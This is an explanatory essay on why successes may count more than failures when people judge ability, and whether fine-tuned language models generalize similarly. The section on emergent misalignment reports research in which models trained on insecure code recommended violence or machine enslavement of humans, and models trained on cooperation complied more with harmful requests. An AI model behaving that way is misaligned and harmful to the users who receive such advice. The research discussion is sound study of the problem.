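# Success, failure and judgments of ability: the reversal of the negativity effect in people and in fine-tuned language models

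## What is the negativity effect, and where is it said to reverse?

People judge a stranger's character from a single act, such as returning a lost wallet or stealing one, when they have no other information. They also judge a student's ability from seeing her solve a very hard problem or fail at it. A well-known claim in social psychology holds that the theft changes an observer's opinion more than the returned wallet does, while solving the problem changes it more than failing does.

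In psychology, *trait inference* means inferring a lasting characteristic of a person from something they did. Observers often do this without being asked, and *The Primacy-of-Warmth Effect on Spontaneous Trait Inferences*, a study of Chinese undergraduates, places these spontaneous inferences in the first stage of forming an impression.

Two kinds of trait matter here. *Morality* is how a person treats others, as in honesty and fairness. *Competence*, which older papers call ability, is what a person is able to do. Some experiments measure *warmth*, a wider trait that includes friendliness and tolerance as well as morality, and the difference can matter. For example, *Judgments of warmth and competence in a computerized paradigm* (Jørgensen, Bäckström and Björklund, 2017) described to participants a person who stopped calling a friend who had developed a drinking problem. The study counted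 this as a cold act, but it is much less immoral than theft.

An act has high *diagnosticity* for a trait if it separates people who have the trait from people who lack it. One can put this as a ratio: the share of honest people who would do the thing in that situation, divided by the share of dishonest people who would. The further the ratio lies from 1, in either direction, the more diagnostic the act. Going for a walk after work, one of the neutral acts that Jørgensen and colleagues used, presumably has a ratio close to 1 for honesty and for intelligence alike, so an observer who hears of it should think neither better nor worse of the walker. (Honesty comes in degrees, of course, and the ratio treats it as something people either have or lack. The idea survives the simplification.)

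The *negativity effect* occurs when a negative act changes a judgment more than an equally extreme positive act does. The *positivity effect* is the reverse. Both definitions require equally extreme acts, so Jørgensen and colleagues had ten judges rate short descriptions of behavior on a nine-point scale. They counted acts rated above 6.4 as clearly warm or clearly competent and acts rated below 3.6 as clearly cold or clearly incompetent, which put both cut-offs the same distance from the midpoint of 5.

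By that standard, the example of the very hard problem is a little unfair. Almost everyone fails at such a problem, so failing is hardly extreme. It would be fairer to compare solving a very hard problem with failing at a very easy one, and a positivity effect, as defined, has to appear in that comparison too.

With this caution, the classic claim fits in four cells:

| Trait judged | Positive act | Negative act |
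|---|---|---|
| Morality | Returns a lost wallet | Steals a wallet (**weighs more**) |
| Competence | Solves a very hard problem (**weighs more**) | Fails at the problem |

Mende-Siedlecki, Baron and Todorov (2013), in *Diagnostic value underlies asymmetric updating of impressions*, assumed both patterns and tried to explain them by how rare people believe each kind of act to be. Other researchers are less sure that the patterns exist. Jørgensen and colleagues reproduced neither the negativity effect for warmth nor the positivity effect for competence when they gave participants information about several people at once, one everyday act at a time.

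The negativity effect may only disappear when people judge competence, so that success and failure count about equally. This weaker version of the reversal is easy to confuse with the one in the table. *The Primacy-of-Warmth Effect on Spontaneous Trait Inferences* reports findings of roughly this kind, which suggest a bias toward negative acts when people infer warmth traits but not when they infer competence traits. An experiment that finds no negativity effect, but doesn't find a positivity effect either, supports only half of the table's bottom row.

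All of this concerns what observers infer, and most of the research leaves open whether they are right. For instance, Jørgensen and colleagues described fictitious people to their participants, so there was no true level of warmth to check the ratings against. Diagnosticity can likewise refer either to how honest and dishonest people really behave or to how an observer believes they behave. The claim in the table depends only on the observer's beliefs. These may be wrong, and an observer with false beliefs about thieves can reason without error from a theft to a false conclusion.

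### From people to language models

A large language model is a program that produces likely continuations of a text. Developers build one by *pre-training*, which means adjusting the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, until it predicts well what comes next in books, news articles, code and web forums. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually requests paired with the answers the trainer wants. The set can be small. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, used 6,000 coding tasks in their best-known experiment, and Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, used 50 demonstrations for each trait they wanted to instill. Fine-tuning makes the chosen answers more probable for the chosen requests, but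 it also changes the weights the model uses for every other request. The examples alone do not determine how those other answers will change. Fine-tuning a model on cooking questions, for example, also changes how it answers questions about tax, perhaps slightly and perhaps a lot.

One idea about what happens on those other requests is that fine-tuning changes which kind of character the model is likely to reproduce. To continue a text well, a model has to capture something about the person writing it or the people in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself; a plausible next sentence depends on what David wants. A *persona* is the kind of speaker or author whose behavior a language model reproduces. Marks and colleagues think the helpful assistant that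 users meet in a chat program is one more persona, and that fine-tuning examples work as evidence about its character. If the assistant gives a certain answer in training, the kinds of character who would give that answer become more probable, and other kinds become less probable. They do not claim that this covers everything a model does, and they leave open how much it misses.

*Emergent misalignment*, the finding that made this idea prominent, is harmful or deceptive behavior on unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write code with security holes, and some of its answers to questions unrelated to code then recommended violence or the enslavement of humans by machines. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports can have a similar effect. "Emergent" here refers to unexpected behaviors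 that researchers find only in sufficiently large or capable models, and Betley and colleagues report that the effect is nearly absent in weaker models.

The effect differs from a simple loss of safety training. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to stop refusing harmful requests, and those models complied without becoming broadly misaligned, whereas models trained to write insecure code typically still refused. Fine-tuning alone does not explain the effect either. Researchers check this with a *matched control*, a model fine-tuned on the same prompts but with good answers instead of bad ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports broad misalignment after training on bad advice in various subjects, and none after training on the corresponding good advice.

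*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that there is still dispute about why a narrow set of examples has such wide effects. The hypothesis of interest here, the *human-mimicry account*, is that a fine-tuned model generalizes from its training examples as a person would infer someone's traits from their acts. A person who learned that a programmer had deliberately planted security holes in a client's software would expect other bad things of him, and on this account something similar happens to the model's persona. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explaining the effect by anthropomorphizing the model, and looks for the explanation in the training data and in how similar those data are in the model's internal representations.

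If the human-mimicry account is right, though, it should apply to competence (the bottom row of the table) as well as to morality. Suppose a researcher makes two copies of a model. She fine-tunes one on excellent work in a single subject and the other on poor work in the same subject, then compares both with the original on subjects that neither training set covered. If people give more weight to success than to failure, the account might seem to predict that the competent training will spread further than the incompetent training. If people weigh the two equally, as the weaker version of the reversal holds, it predicts no difference.

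In research on emergent misalignment, the model trained on good answers usually serves as a control and is expected to change little. In this design, it is one of the two models under study. A researcher who measured only harmful behavior would not notice if it had become better at everything.

The comparison also needs examples of work that is poor but not immoral, and it can be hard to tell which kind a piece of work is. A saboteur might leave a security hole in a program, but so might someone who never learned better. In the comments on *The Persona Selection Model* on the web forum LessWrong, one critic argued that most people who write insecure code are well-meaning and badly trained, so one could just as easily have used the persona account to predict no emergent misalignment at all. The reply was that the training examples look malicious because the holes are inserted for no apparent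 reason. The critic was not persuaded, and answered that lazy programmers leave the same sort of holes every day. Whether the training set belongs in the top or bottom row of the table depends on who is right.

### Strength and breadth

"Weighs more" and "spreads further" mean different things, although they have been used interchangeably so far. The argument from people to models depends on the difference.

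The *strength* of an inference is how much an act changes the judgment of one trait. Its *breadth*, for an observer, is how many other judgments change as well. Someone who watches a student solve a very hard geometry problem may make a strong inference and become almost certain that she is good at geometry. The inference is also broad across tasks if he now expects her to be good at chemistry, and broad across traits if he now expects her to be honest. Psychologists call this spread across traits a *halo effect* when a good impression of one trait improves the impression of another, and a *horn effect* when a bad impression damages it.

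For models, breadth means how far a trained behavior extends to tasks and topics absent from the training data.

The human experiments mostly measure strength. In the first two of their three experiments, Jørgensen and colleagues asked participants to rate a person on one trait, warmth in one experiment and competence in the other, by moving a bar between 0 and 100 after each new act. Participants also estimated how likely each person was to do certain other things in the future. This goes beyond strength, since helping an ill neighbor with the laundry is a different act from helping an old woman who has fallen in the street, but both acts are warm. A participant could answer all of these questions without forming any view on whether the helpful neighbor was clever.

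Research on emergent misalignment instead starts with how a model behaves outside its training task. A model trained on insecure code predictably writes insecure code, but it is surprising that it also gives misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues therefore took as their main measure the share of misaligned answers to eight questions on other subjects. This share still partly mixes the two quantities. A model that answers one question badly every time and a model that answers all eight badly one time in eight would get the same share, although only the second has changed on every question. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* criticizes the field for lacking a systematic way to report the shape of a model's misalignment as well as its amount.

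In models, the strength of an effect on one trait appears to be only a rough guide to its breadth, meaning how much other traits change. Hunter and colleagues used prompts, examples and two kinds of training to push a model toward one of 24 traits, such as cooperation or spitefulness, and then measured the change in all the others. Over 237 successful attempts, the other traits changed on average about a quarter as much as the intended one. Stronger effects on the intended trait tended to come with larger effects elsewhere, but the rank correlation was only 0.45 (where 1 would mean that the two always rise together and 0 that they are unrelated). Some of the change elsewhere was also drift, meaning that the models shifted in characteristic ways whichever trait the researchers aimed at, so that part cannot count as spread from the intended trait.

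Research on people is also an unreliable guide to the direction of the spread. Hunter and colleagues used correlations between traits in human personality research to predict which traits would move together after fine-tuning on demonstrations. The predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.32 with the results, which was better than chance but missed a lot. For example, fine-tuning on cooperative behavior made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, although human psychology predicts the opposite. The 24 traits were dispositions, such as power-seeking and narcissism, and the experiment did not try to make a model more or less able.

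A positivity effect in people therefore settles less about models than it first appears to. An observer can give great weight to a success and still draw a conclusion only about the skill on display. Someone who sees a brilliant chess game, for example, may conclude only that the winner is brilliant at chess. A model that generalized this way would improve sharply on the kind of work in its training set and hardly change on anything else. The strength of the effect would match the bottom row of the table, but the effects of competent training would spread no further than those of incompetent training.

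## Why would a success reveal more about ability than a failure?

Someone who slam-dunks a basketball must be good at basketball, but someone who misses may be good or bad at it, since even the best players miss sometimes. *Evolutionary Influences on Attribution and Affect* (2017) uses this example to illustrate a model that the psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer published in 1979. Explanations of the positivity effect for competence often start from that model.

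The model concerns an observer's beliefs about which acts are possible for which people. Suppose the observer ranks people from very unintelligent to very intelligent and has some idea of what a person at each level might do. Reeder and Brewer called such a set of beliefs a *schema*. They distinguished schemas by how tightly a level of the trait restricts what a person might do.

In a *fully restrictive* schema, each level of a trait allows only the behavior that matches it. For example, an observer might think that tidy people always keep a tidy desk and that untidy people never do. Seeing one desk, tidy or untidy, is then enough for him to judge whether its owner is a tidy person.

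In a *partially restrictive* schema, people at each level of a trait can act in a range of ways, and the range is about as wide at one end of the scale as at the other. Friendliness seems to work like this. A friendly person may snap at a waiter because she is in a bad mood, and an unfriendly one may be charming at a party, so an observer learns little from a single friendly or unfriendly act.

In a *hierarchically restrictive* schema, people at one end of a trait scale are expected to show a wide range of behavior, and people at the other end a narrow range. *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* (Rusconi, Sacchi and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments in which Reeder and colleagues found this pattern for intelligence. Participants thought a very unintelligent person was unlikely to be able to pass as highly intelligent, but a very intelligent person was more capable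 of acting unintelligent. The pattern was reversed for honesty. Participants thought a very dishonest person, if rewarded for it, would be more likely to try to act very honestly than a very honest person would be to try to act very dishonestly.

The directions differ because competence limits what people *can* do, while morality limits what they are *willing* to do. Nothing prevents an able student from failing an exam. She may be tired or bored, or she may fail on purpose. An unable student can't pass a hard exam just by wanting to. With morality, it is the bad end of the scale that has the freedom. A thief can leave a wallet alone, and he often has a good reason to, for example because someone is watching or because he wants people to trust him. An honest person could physically take the wallet, but the observer assumes that she won't. (Reeder and colleagues built this difference into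 their questions, asking what people could do when the trait was competence and what they would try to do when it was morality.)

According to Rusconi and colleagues, the schema also implies that moderately intelligent people can do very unintelligent things in some situations but hardly ever extremely intelligent ones. The pattern is reversed for honesty, where moderately honest people can do very honest things but seldom very dishonest ones.

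Not every trait has a hierarchical schema. *Evolutionary Influences on Attribution and Affect* classifies intelligence, creativity, honesty and loyalty as hierarchical, but sociability, studiousness, friendliness and charity as partially restrictive. For moral traits, the paper connects this division to Kant's distinction between perfect duties, such as not lying, which allow no exceptions, and imperfect duties, such as giving to charity, which people may sometimes neglect. In experiments it describes, participants gave up a good opinion of someone faster when the person violated a perfect duty than an imperfect one.

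If friendliness has a partially restrictive schema, Reeder and Brewer's model predicts no negativity effect for unfriendly acts. Jørgensen and colleagues found no negativity effect for warmth, but this result is therefore weaker evidence against the model than the same result for theft would be.

### The argument in numbers

If we take the schema literally, people without the ability can *never* solve the problem, so a single solution makes the observer certain that the solver has it. It is more realistic to give people without the ability a small chance of solving it by luck. The observer can then use Bayes' rule to work out how far to change his mind.

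Suppose that a thousand students attempt a very hard problem and that half of them are able. (The percentages for students and thieves, here and below, are invented.) The able students solve it 60% of the time and the others 5% of the time, so 300 able students and 25 others solve it. An observer who knows only that a student solved the problem should be 300/325, or about 92%, confident that she is able. Of the 675 students who fail, 200 are able, so after a failure the observer should be about 30% confident that the student is able. From a starting point of 50%, a success raises the observer's confidence by about 42 percentage points, while a failure lowers it by only about 20.

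In general, let *p* be the observer's belief that the student is able before he sees anything, *a* the chance that an able student succeeds, and *u* the chance that an unable one does. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{able} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,u}, \qquad P(\text{able} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{p\,(1-a)}{p\,(1-a) + (1-p)(1-u)}.$$

The same rule applies to morality. Suppose 30% of immoral people and 1% of moral people would steal a wallet left on a café table. An observer who starts out 50% confident that a woman is moral should be 3% confident after seeing her steal the wallet, and 59% confident after seeing her leave it. The theft lowers his confidence by 47 points and the honest act raises it by 9, and this greater weight of bad behavior is the negativity effect.

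The numbers so far fit the classic claim, but the result for competence depends on the problem being hard. On an easy problem, which able students solve 99% of the time and unable students 60%, a success raises belief in a student's ability only to 62%, while a failure lowers it to 2%.

| Situation (invented numbers) | Positive act, with the trait | Positive act, without it | Belief after the positive act | Belief after the negative act |
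|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem | 60% | 5% | 92% | 30% |
| Wallet on a café table | 99% | 70% | 59% | 3% |
| Easy problem | 99% | 60% | 62% | 2% |

The wallet case is almost the same as the easy problem, because not stealing is an easy test of morality in the sense that most people pass it. With an even prior, a positive act moves belief further than a negative one exactly when the chance of a positive act from someone who has the trait and the chance from someone who lacks it add up to less than 100%. The sum is 65% for the hard problem, 169% for the wallet and 159% for the easy problem.

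This suggests that the contrast between morality and competence could partly be a contrast between easy and hard tests. Morality has hard tests too, such as hiding a fugitive at the risk of one's own life, which few people would do. Learning that someone had done so would presumably change an observer's opinion much more than learning that someone had declined. If so, there is a positivity effect for morality as well, but theft doesn't show it because refraining from theft is easy.

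There is good evidence that observers take difficulty into account when they judge skill. Mercier, de Lanerolle and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Arithmetic Skill from Speed and Accuracy*, give the example of choosing between a teacher who has solved an easy problem and one who has failed at a hard one. Neither fact helps much, because both outcomes are common. In their experiment, 224 participants learned whether a fictitious person had solved one arithmetic problem within 30 seconds, then predicted whether that person would solve each of 14 others. The average predictions tracked the actual success rates of people who had solved, or failed at, the same problem. A Bayesian model accounted for 89% of the variation in those predictions, compared with 39% for a cruder rule in which a success proves a skill at least equal to the problem's difficulty and a failure proves a skill no greater.

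The Bayesian model in this study assumes that someone whose skill exceeds a problem's difficulty by a certain amount fails as often as someone whose skill falls short by the same amount succeeds, so it contains nothing like a one-way schema. In such a model, success is stronger evidence about skill than failure only on problems too hard for the average person. Mercier and colleagues did not set out to test Reeder and Brewer's schema, but their results make it less obvious that one needs the schema to explain how people judge skill from a single outcome.

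The schema may still be necessary for the positivity effect, which by definition has to hold between equally extreme acts. In the table, solving the hard problem raises belief by 42 points, and failing at the easy one lowers it by 48. That comparison shows no positivity effect, although the hard problem seemed to show one.

The part of the schema that lets able people fail at anything, including easy problems, could bring the positivity effect back. Suppose that a lapse of attention spoils one attempt in ten, for able and unable students alike. The able then fail at the easy problem about 11% of the time and the unable 46%, so a failure lowers belief in a student's ability by only 31 points, to 19%. Solving the hard problem still raises belief to 92%, because lapses reduce the successes of both groups in the same proportion. The positivity effect has returned, but it required both a hard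 task and an observer who believes that lapses are fairly common and flukes rare.

### Do observers simply give more weight to rare acts?

The rarity explanation of Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues is simpler. Highly skilled acts and immoral acts are both rare, so a single principle covers both halves of the reversal, without assumptions about what able or honest people can do. Rarity also gives a reason for competence to differ from morality. Fiske's (1980) earlier account, in *Attention and weight in person perception*, offers no obvious reason, because it ties how informative an act is to how extreme and how negative it is.

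The rarity account sounds like a rival to the Bayesian argument. For a consistent reasoner who considers only two outcomes, though, they can't disagree about which outcome weighs more. To see why, let *r* be the probability that the observer gives to a success, and let $p_S$ and $p_F$ be his beliefs that the student is able after a success and after a failure. Then $r\,p_S$ is the probability that she is able and succeeds, and $(1-r)\,p_F$ is the probability that she is able and fails. An able student must do one or the other, so these add up to the belief he started with:

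$$r\,p_S + (1-r)\,p_F = p.$$

In other words, the belief that he expects to hold afterward, on average, equals the belief that he holds now. This makes sense. If he expected to become more confident on average, he should be more confident already. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{p_S - p}{p - p_F} = \frac{1-r}{r}.$$

The left side compares how far the two outcomes move his belief, and the right side compares how likely they are. If a success is half as likely as a failure, it must move belief twice as far. In the hard-problem example, 32.5% of students succeed and 67.5% fail, so a success is about half as likely as a failure, and it moves belief about twice as far (42 points compared with 20). In the wallet example, an honest act is between five and six times as likely as a theft, and the theft moves belief between five and six times as far.

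An experiment showing that observers give more weight to rare acts is therefore not evidence against the schema. The schema may even explain why observers think the acts are rare. If people who lack the ability cannot solve a problem, and people who have it sometimes fail, solutions will be less common than if everyone with the ability always succeeded.

The accounts can make different predictions when an act is rare among students in general but not for the student being judged. In the equation, *r* is the probability that this particular student succeeds, given what the observer already believes about her. Suppose she has a good reputation and the observer is already 90% confident that she is able. The problem is just as hard as before, and most students still fail it, but he now gives her a 54.5% chance of solving it. A success raises his belief by 9 points and a failure lowers it by 11.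 He would give more weight to the success if he weighed acts by their frequency among students in general, but slightly more to the failure if he followed Bayes' rule, at least as measured in percentage points.

In *Flexible diagnosticity in person impression formation*, Ziegler, McCaughey and Fiedler (2026) described the people to be judged as psychotherapy patients and varied how much positive and negative behavior participants should expect. Acts that violated the expectation for the group produced the strongest judgments. Their first experiment showed that diagnosticity also depends on the question the observer is trying to answer. Participants choosing someone for a job gave more weight to information relevant to the job profile, which varied. Neither result fits an account in which each act has a fixed weight based on its overall frequency.

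When there is a third possible outcome, a rare outcome can be completely undiagnostic. Hardly any students hum throughout an exam, but if able and unable students are equally likely to do it, an observer who hears a student humming should not change his opinion of her ability. If he considered only rarity, he would change it a lot. With only two outcomes, rarity determines which one should change his opinion more, but not whether either should change it much.

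Real observers also reason inconsistently. Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Yourself*, found that details in a story shifted participants' beliefs even when they had no diagnostic value. Observers can also overlook details that are diagnostic. In a second experiment by Mercier and colleagues, 354 participants learned that someone had either solved a problem or failed to solve it within a limit of 20 or 40 seconds. A success under the shorter limit should be stronger evidence of skill, and a failure under it weaker evidence of a lack of skill, but the participants did not seem to take the limit into account. The equation relates the probability an observer assigns to an act to the change in his beliefs, but a real person may never have made the two consistent.

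Fear of the consequences could also affect these judgments. *Evolutionary Influences on Attribution and Affect* argues that humans evolved to watch for dishonest and disloyal companions, who could deprive them of resources they needed to survive. Observers with this tendency might react to a theft more strongly than the frequency of theft justifies. According to the paper, they have much less at stake in someone else's slam dunk. The positivity effect for competence would therefore depend on the statistics alone and might be weaker.

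### Effort, luck and help

Almost by definition, only someone with high ability can do something that requires high ability. But the observer sees only that the student succeeded and has to decide whether her success required high ability. Psychologists call it *discounting* when an observer infers less ability from a success because something else may have helped produce it.

Luck makes a success less informative. Suppose the hard problem is a multiple-choice question with four options, and everyone who cannot solve it guesses. The able now answer correctly 70% of the time and the unable about 29%. A correct answer raises the observer's belief to only 71%, instead of 92% without guessing. A wrong answer still lowers it to 30%, because guessing removes a quarter of the failures in both groups and leaves their ratio unchanged. The success and the failure now move belief by almost the same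 amount.

Help has the same effect if able and unable students are equally likely to get it. If half of each group had seen the answer in advance, a success would raise belief only to 60%, while a failure would still lower it to 30%. The failure would then count for more, even though the problem is just as hard. Lapses instead weaken the evidence from failure and leave the evidence from success unchanged, as in the easy-problem example. Much of the argument for a positivity effect depends on whether observers think more readily of lapses or of luck and help.

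Effort doesn't help everyone equally. In the mathematical model from *Diagnostic Feedback under Hidden Task Difficulty* (2025), the chance of success depends on ability plus effort minus the task's difficulty. Extra effort helps most when a person is close to what the task requires. On an easy task, it helps the less able person more, since they might otherwise fail, but on a hard task it helps the more able person more, because the less able person is too far below the requirement for effort to make much difference.

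Suppose that, on the hard problem, great effort raises the able students' chance of success from 60% to 75% and the unable students' chance from 5% to 11%, while very little effort lowers them to 43% and 2%. After a success, the observer should be 87% confident of the student's ability if she tried very hard and 96% confident if she barely tried. After a failure, the observer should be 22% confident if she tried very hard and 37% confident if she barely tried. Great effort is therefore only a modest reason to discount a success, and information about effort makes more difference after a failure.

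This is a softer version of Reeder's 1997 argument. Weary, Reich and Tobin (2001), in *The Role of Contextual Constraints and Chronic Expectancies on Behavior Categorizations*, report his view that observers may believe a strong performance requires high ability, whereas a weak performance requires neither high nor low ability. Observers would then adjust for task difficulty only after a failure. Two of these three researchers had earlier suggested that observers adjust after both outcomes. The easy-problem example partly supports that suggestion, since a success there is much weaker evidence of ability than a success on the hard problem.

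Weary and colleagues showed undergraduates the same silent video of an 11-year-old boy solving puzzles from an intelligence test. Some read beforehand that the boy had met the time limits, and others that he had missed them. Some also had to keep an eight-digit number in mind while they watched. These distracted participants judged the boy's intelligence in line with what they had read. The others seemed to correct for that information deliberately. The results also suggested that people correct for the difficulty of the task more habitually, with less attention.

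People apply similar reasoning to themselves. Muenks (2016), in *The Role of College Students' Perceptions of Effort Source on Self-Evaluations*, gave 210 college students hypothetical situations involving mathematics. When the effort came from a task feeling difficult, the students took greater effort as a sign of lower ability. This would follow if they thought of performance as the sum of ability and effort, as most participants did when Yates, Jagacinski and Taubman (1979), in *Academic Performance as a Perceived Function of Ability and Effort*, asked them to predict the grades of imaginary students. On this view, if two students get the same grade and one worked harder for it, her ability must have contributed less.

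Observers often can't see effort, so they may have to estimate it together with ability. A single failure could mean that a student lacks ability or that she didn't try. Some people seem to exploit this ambiguity. Xiang, Gershman and Gerstenberg (2026), in *A signaling theory of self-handicapping*, study people who deliberately make their own performance worse to protect or improve how competent they look. A student who goes to a party the night before an exam gives others a reason to discount a failure, and if she passes, she looks cleverer than if she had stayed in to study.

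## Which experiments found the reversal in people?

For success to count for more than failure as the schema predicts, an observer must believe that able people sometimes perform badly but people without ability hardly ever perform very well, treat a success as better evidence than a failure, and change their opinion of the person's ability more after a success. Most experiments test only one of these steps. Some of the experiments cited for the reversal found only a weaker version, in which the negativity effect is absent for competence but no opposite effect replaces it.

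### Beliefs about what people can do

Reeder, Henderson and Sullivan (1982) tested the first step. They named a trait and asked participants what to expect of someone who had it, which is the reverse of inferring a trait from an act. According to Rusconi and colleagues, the experiments covered moral traits, abilities and preferences, and the questions were about what a person can do, what they try to do, and how often they actually do it.

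The findings that support the schema, about who could pass as unintelligent and who would try to act honestly, come from the first two questions. Both concern deliberate performances, but most failures aren't deliberate. To learn from a failure, an observer needs to know how often able people fail, not just whether they could. This third question comes closest to what Bayes' rule requires. In the easy-problem example, an able student could fail on purpose whenever she liked, but she fails only 1% of the time, so a failure is still strong evidence that a student isn't able.

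With that question, there was little contrast between skill and morality. In the first experiment, participants thought that people with a moderate level of a trait did very good things more often than very bad ones, and the difference was about as large for skill as for morality. In the second, participants judged how often people with extreme traits did moderately good or bad things, and their answers showed no clear difference between the two domains.

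The first of these results fits the schema for morality but goes against it for competence, where the schema implies that moderately able people do very poor work more readily than excellent work. A defender of the schema could reply that ordinary people *can* do very poor work but usually don't. That may be true, but then the schema alone does not explain why an observer should learn more from excellent work than from very poor work.

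### Judgments in which success counts for more

Skowronski and Carlston (1987), in *Social judgment and social memory*, used a measure similar to Reeder's frequency question but got a different result. They asked how likely honest, dishonest, intelligent and stupid people were to do things that did not fit those traits. According to Rusconi and colleagues, the answers followed the schema. Participants expected stupid acts from intelligent people more than clever acts from stupid people, and honest acts from dishonest people more than dishonest acts from honest people.

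Answers like these bear on how diagnostic an act is. Suppose an observer thinks that 60% of stupid people and 30% of intelligent people would do a certain stupid thing, and that 40% of intelligent people and 5% of stupid people would do a certain clever thing. The stupid act is then twice as likely from a stupid person, but the clever act is eight times as likely from an intelligent one, so the clever act is the better evidence. (These percentages are invented.)

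According to *The Primacy-of-Warmth Effect on Spontaneous Trait Inferences*, participants in the 1987 study generally judged negative acts to be more diagnostic of honesty or dishonesty, and positive acts to be more diagnostic of intelligence or stupidity. For competence, this is a positivity effect and not just the absence of a negativity effect, at least in people's beliefs about which acts are diagnostic.

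The study included both moderate and extreme acts, and Skowronski and Carlston combined the two when they analyzed acts that did not fit the trait. The pattern could therefore come mostly from the extreme acts, and it may not hold for everyday judgments. Rusconi and colleagues suspect something like this, and in their own experiments on moderate traits and acts, participants expected unfair acts from fair people more than fair acts from unfair people.

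Researchers can also compare the weight of good and bad acts by attributing both to the same person. If a man returns one wallet and steals another, and the two acts are equally extreme and carry equal weight, they should roughly cancel out. Rusconi and colleagues group Skowronski and Carlston's second experiment with studies of this general kind, in which participants combine several pieces of information into one judgment. They also report that Wojciszke and colleagues, who used such a method, found a positivity effect in impressions of competence based on moderate acts.

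*Negativity and positivity effects in person perception and inference* (1992) describes two experiments with 190 undergraduates in total. In the first, participants read about people's behavior in various situations and inferred their traits. Negative behavior was more informative than positive behavior about morality, but less informative about ability. Like Skowronski and Carlston's result, this supports the full reversal.

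The second experiment examined overall impressions of a person rather than judgments of particular traits. It tested whether ability traits or moral traits would have more influence when combined, as in someone who is brilliant but dishonest. There were strong negativity effects. The paper cautiously concludes that a negative moral trait may affect an overall impression more than an equally extreme positive ability trait.

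The negative trait in that comparison is moral and the positive one is not, so the result could mean that negative traits count for more or that moral traits do. The second explanation is plausible, since Rusconi and colleagues cite several studies in which morality influenced overall impressions more than competence or sociability did. The two experiments are compatible under either explanation. Brilliant work can greatly raise an observer's opinion of a colleague's ability without making the observer like the colleague much more, so a study that measures only overall impressions could miss a positivity effect for competence.

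Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues report that competent acts weighed more heavily than incompetent ones when people evaluated ability, and immoral acts weighed more heavily than moral ones when they evaluated morality. In both domains, people perceived the acts that weighed more as less frequent.

Their finding is hard to reconcile with Reeder's frequency result. Reeder's participants thought that ordinary people do very skillful things more often than very unskillful ones. If they were right, the rarity account would predict a negativity effect for competence, because very unskillful acts would be rarer.

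Both findings could be right if the studies used different acts. Multiplying two large numbers in one's head and parking a car without hitting anything are both competent acts, but only the first is rare. How common competent behavior seems therefore depends on which acts the experimenter lists. If the list contains many feats but only ordinary mistakes, competence will look rare, and participants who give rare acts more weight will appear to show a positivity effect. A fair test would compare the feats with equally extreme blunders.

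### What brain imaging adds

Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues also measured brain activity while participants changed their impressions of people. They built on earlier studies that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures activity in different parts of the brain indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. In one of these studies, *The neural dynamics of updating person impressions* (Mende-Siedlecki, Cai and Todorov, 2012), participants saw each face five times in a row, each time with a different behavior. This lets researchers compare brain activity when a new behavior fits the earlier ones with activity when it conflicts with them.

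In the 2013 study, activity in the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, toward the lower side of the front of the brain, increased especially when participants updated an impression because of a diagnostic act. Activity there also varied with how common people thought the acts were. Three regions on the left side showed similar patterns, but in further analyses they responded mainly to updates based on immoral acts.

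The result for the right side, which comes from a measure other than ratings, somewhat supports the idea that a single principle covers both domains. Participants who rate a thief may partly report what they think a decent person should say about thieves, but it is harder to see how that would produce activity that follows the perceived frequency of acts.

The results for the left side are weaker support for the single principle that frequency explains both effects. If only frequency mattered, a rare competent act and an equally rare immoral act should have similar effects. But some regions respond mainly to immoral acts, which suggests that immorality also matters in itself, perhaps because a dishonest person is a threat. That would help explain the negativity effect for morality, but not a positivity effect for competence.

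It is also unclear whether the increases in brain activity reflect a change in the stored impression or only a response to inconsistency. Someone who sees a well-behaved man steal something may change their opinion of him, but will probably also be surprised. In *Neural dissociations between meaningful and mere inconsistency in impression updating*, Mende-Siedlecki and Todorov designed an fMRI experiment to distinguish these explanations. Some of the people their participants encountered changed in a way that revealed something about them, while others merely did something inconsistent with their previous act.

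Even if the activity reflects a changed impression, it can't show whether observers rely on rarity or on diagnosticity. The two usually occur together, so separating them would require acts that are rare but uninformative about ability, such as humming throughout an exam. If the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex responded as strongly to the humming as to a brilliant answer, its activity would reflect rarity.

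Brain responses also can't show whether a success or a failure changed a person's opinion more. More activity after the success could mean that the opinion changed more, or only that changing it took more effort. The evidence that success weighs more therefore has to come from people's judgments, and imaging is useful mainly for choosing between explanations of those judgments.

### Experiments in which the negativity effect is only missing

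Another method is to ask people how much evidence they want before they apply a trait word to someone. Rothbart and Park (1986) found that positive traits are generally hard to confirm and easy to disconfirm, and negative traits the reverse. According to Rusconi and colleagues, "intelligent" and "honest" both took many instances to confirm and few to disconfirm. For intelligence, this looks like a negativity effect, the opposite of what the reversal predicts.

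Tausch, Kenworthy and Hewstone (2007), in *The confirmability and disconfirmability of trait concepts revisited*, examined whether the negativity effect depends on the kind of trait. They first selected traits that represented warmth and competence, and in their second study they found a strong negativity effect for warmth and a reduced or absent one for competence. The competence result is at most the weaker version of the reversal.

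The invented numbers from earlier show what a true reversal would look like with this method for an observer who starts out undecided, treats each act as separate evidence, and applies the trait word once he is 95% confident.

| Situation | Positive acts needed to confirm the good trait | Negative acts needed to confirm the bad trait |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problem | 2 successes | 4 failures |
| Wallet on a café table | 9 honest acts | 1 theft |
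| Easy problem | 6 successes | 1 failure |

With a positivity effect, people would need fewer clever acts to call someone intelligent than stupid acts to call someone unintelligent, a pattern similar to the first row. The third row shows how judgments of competence can instead produce a negativity effect when people have easy tasks in mind.

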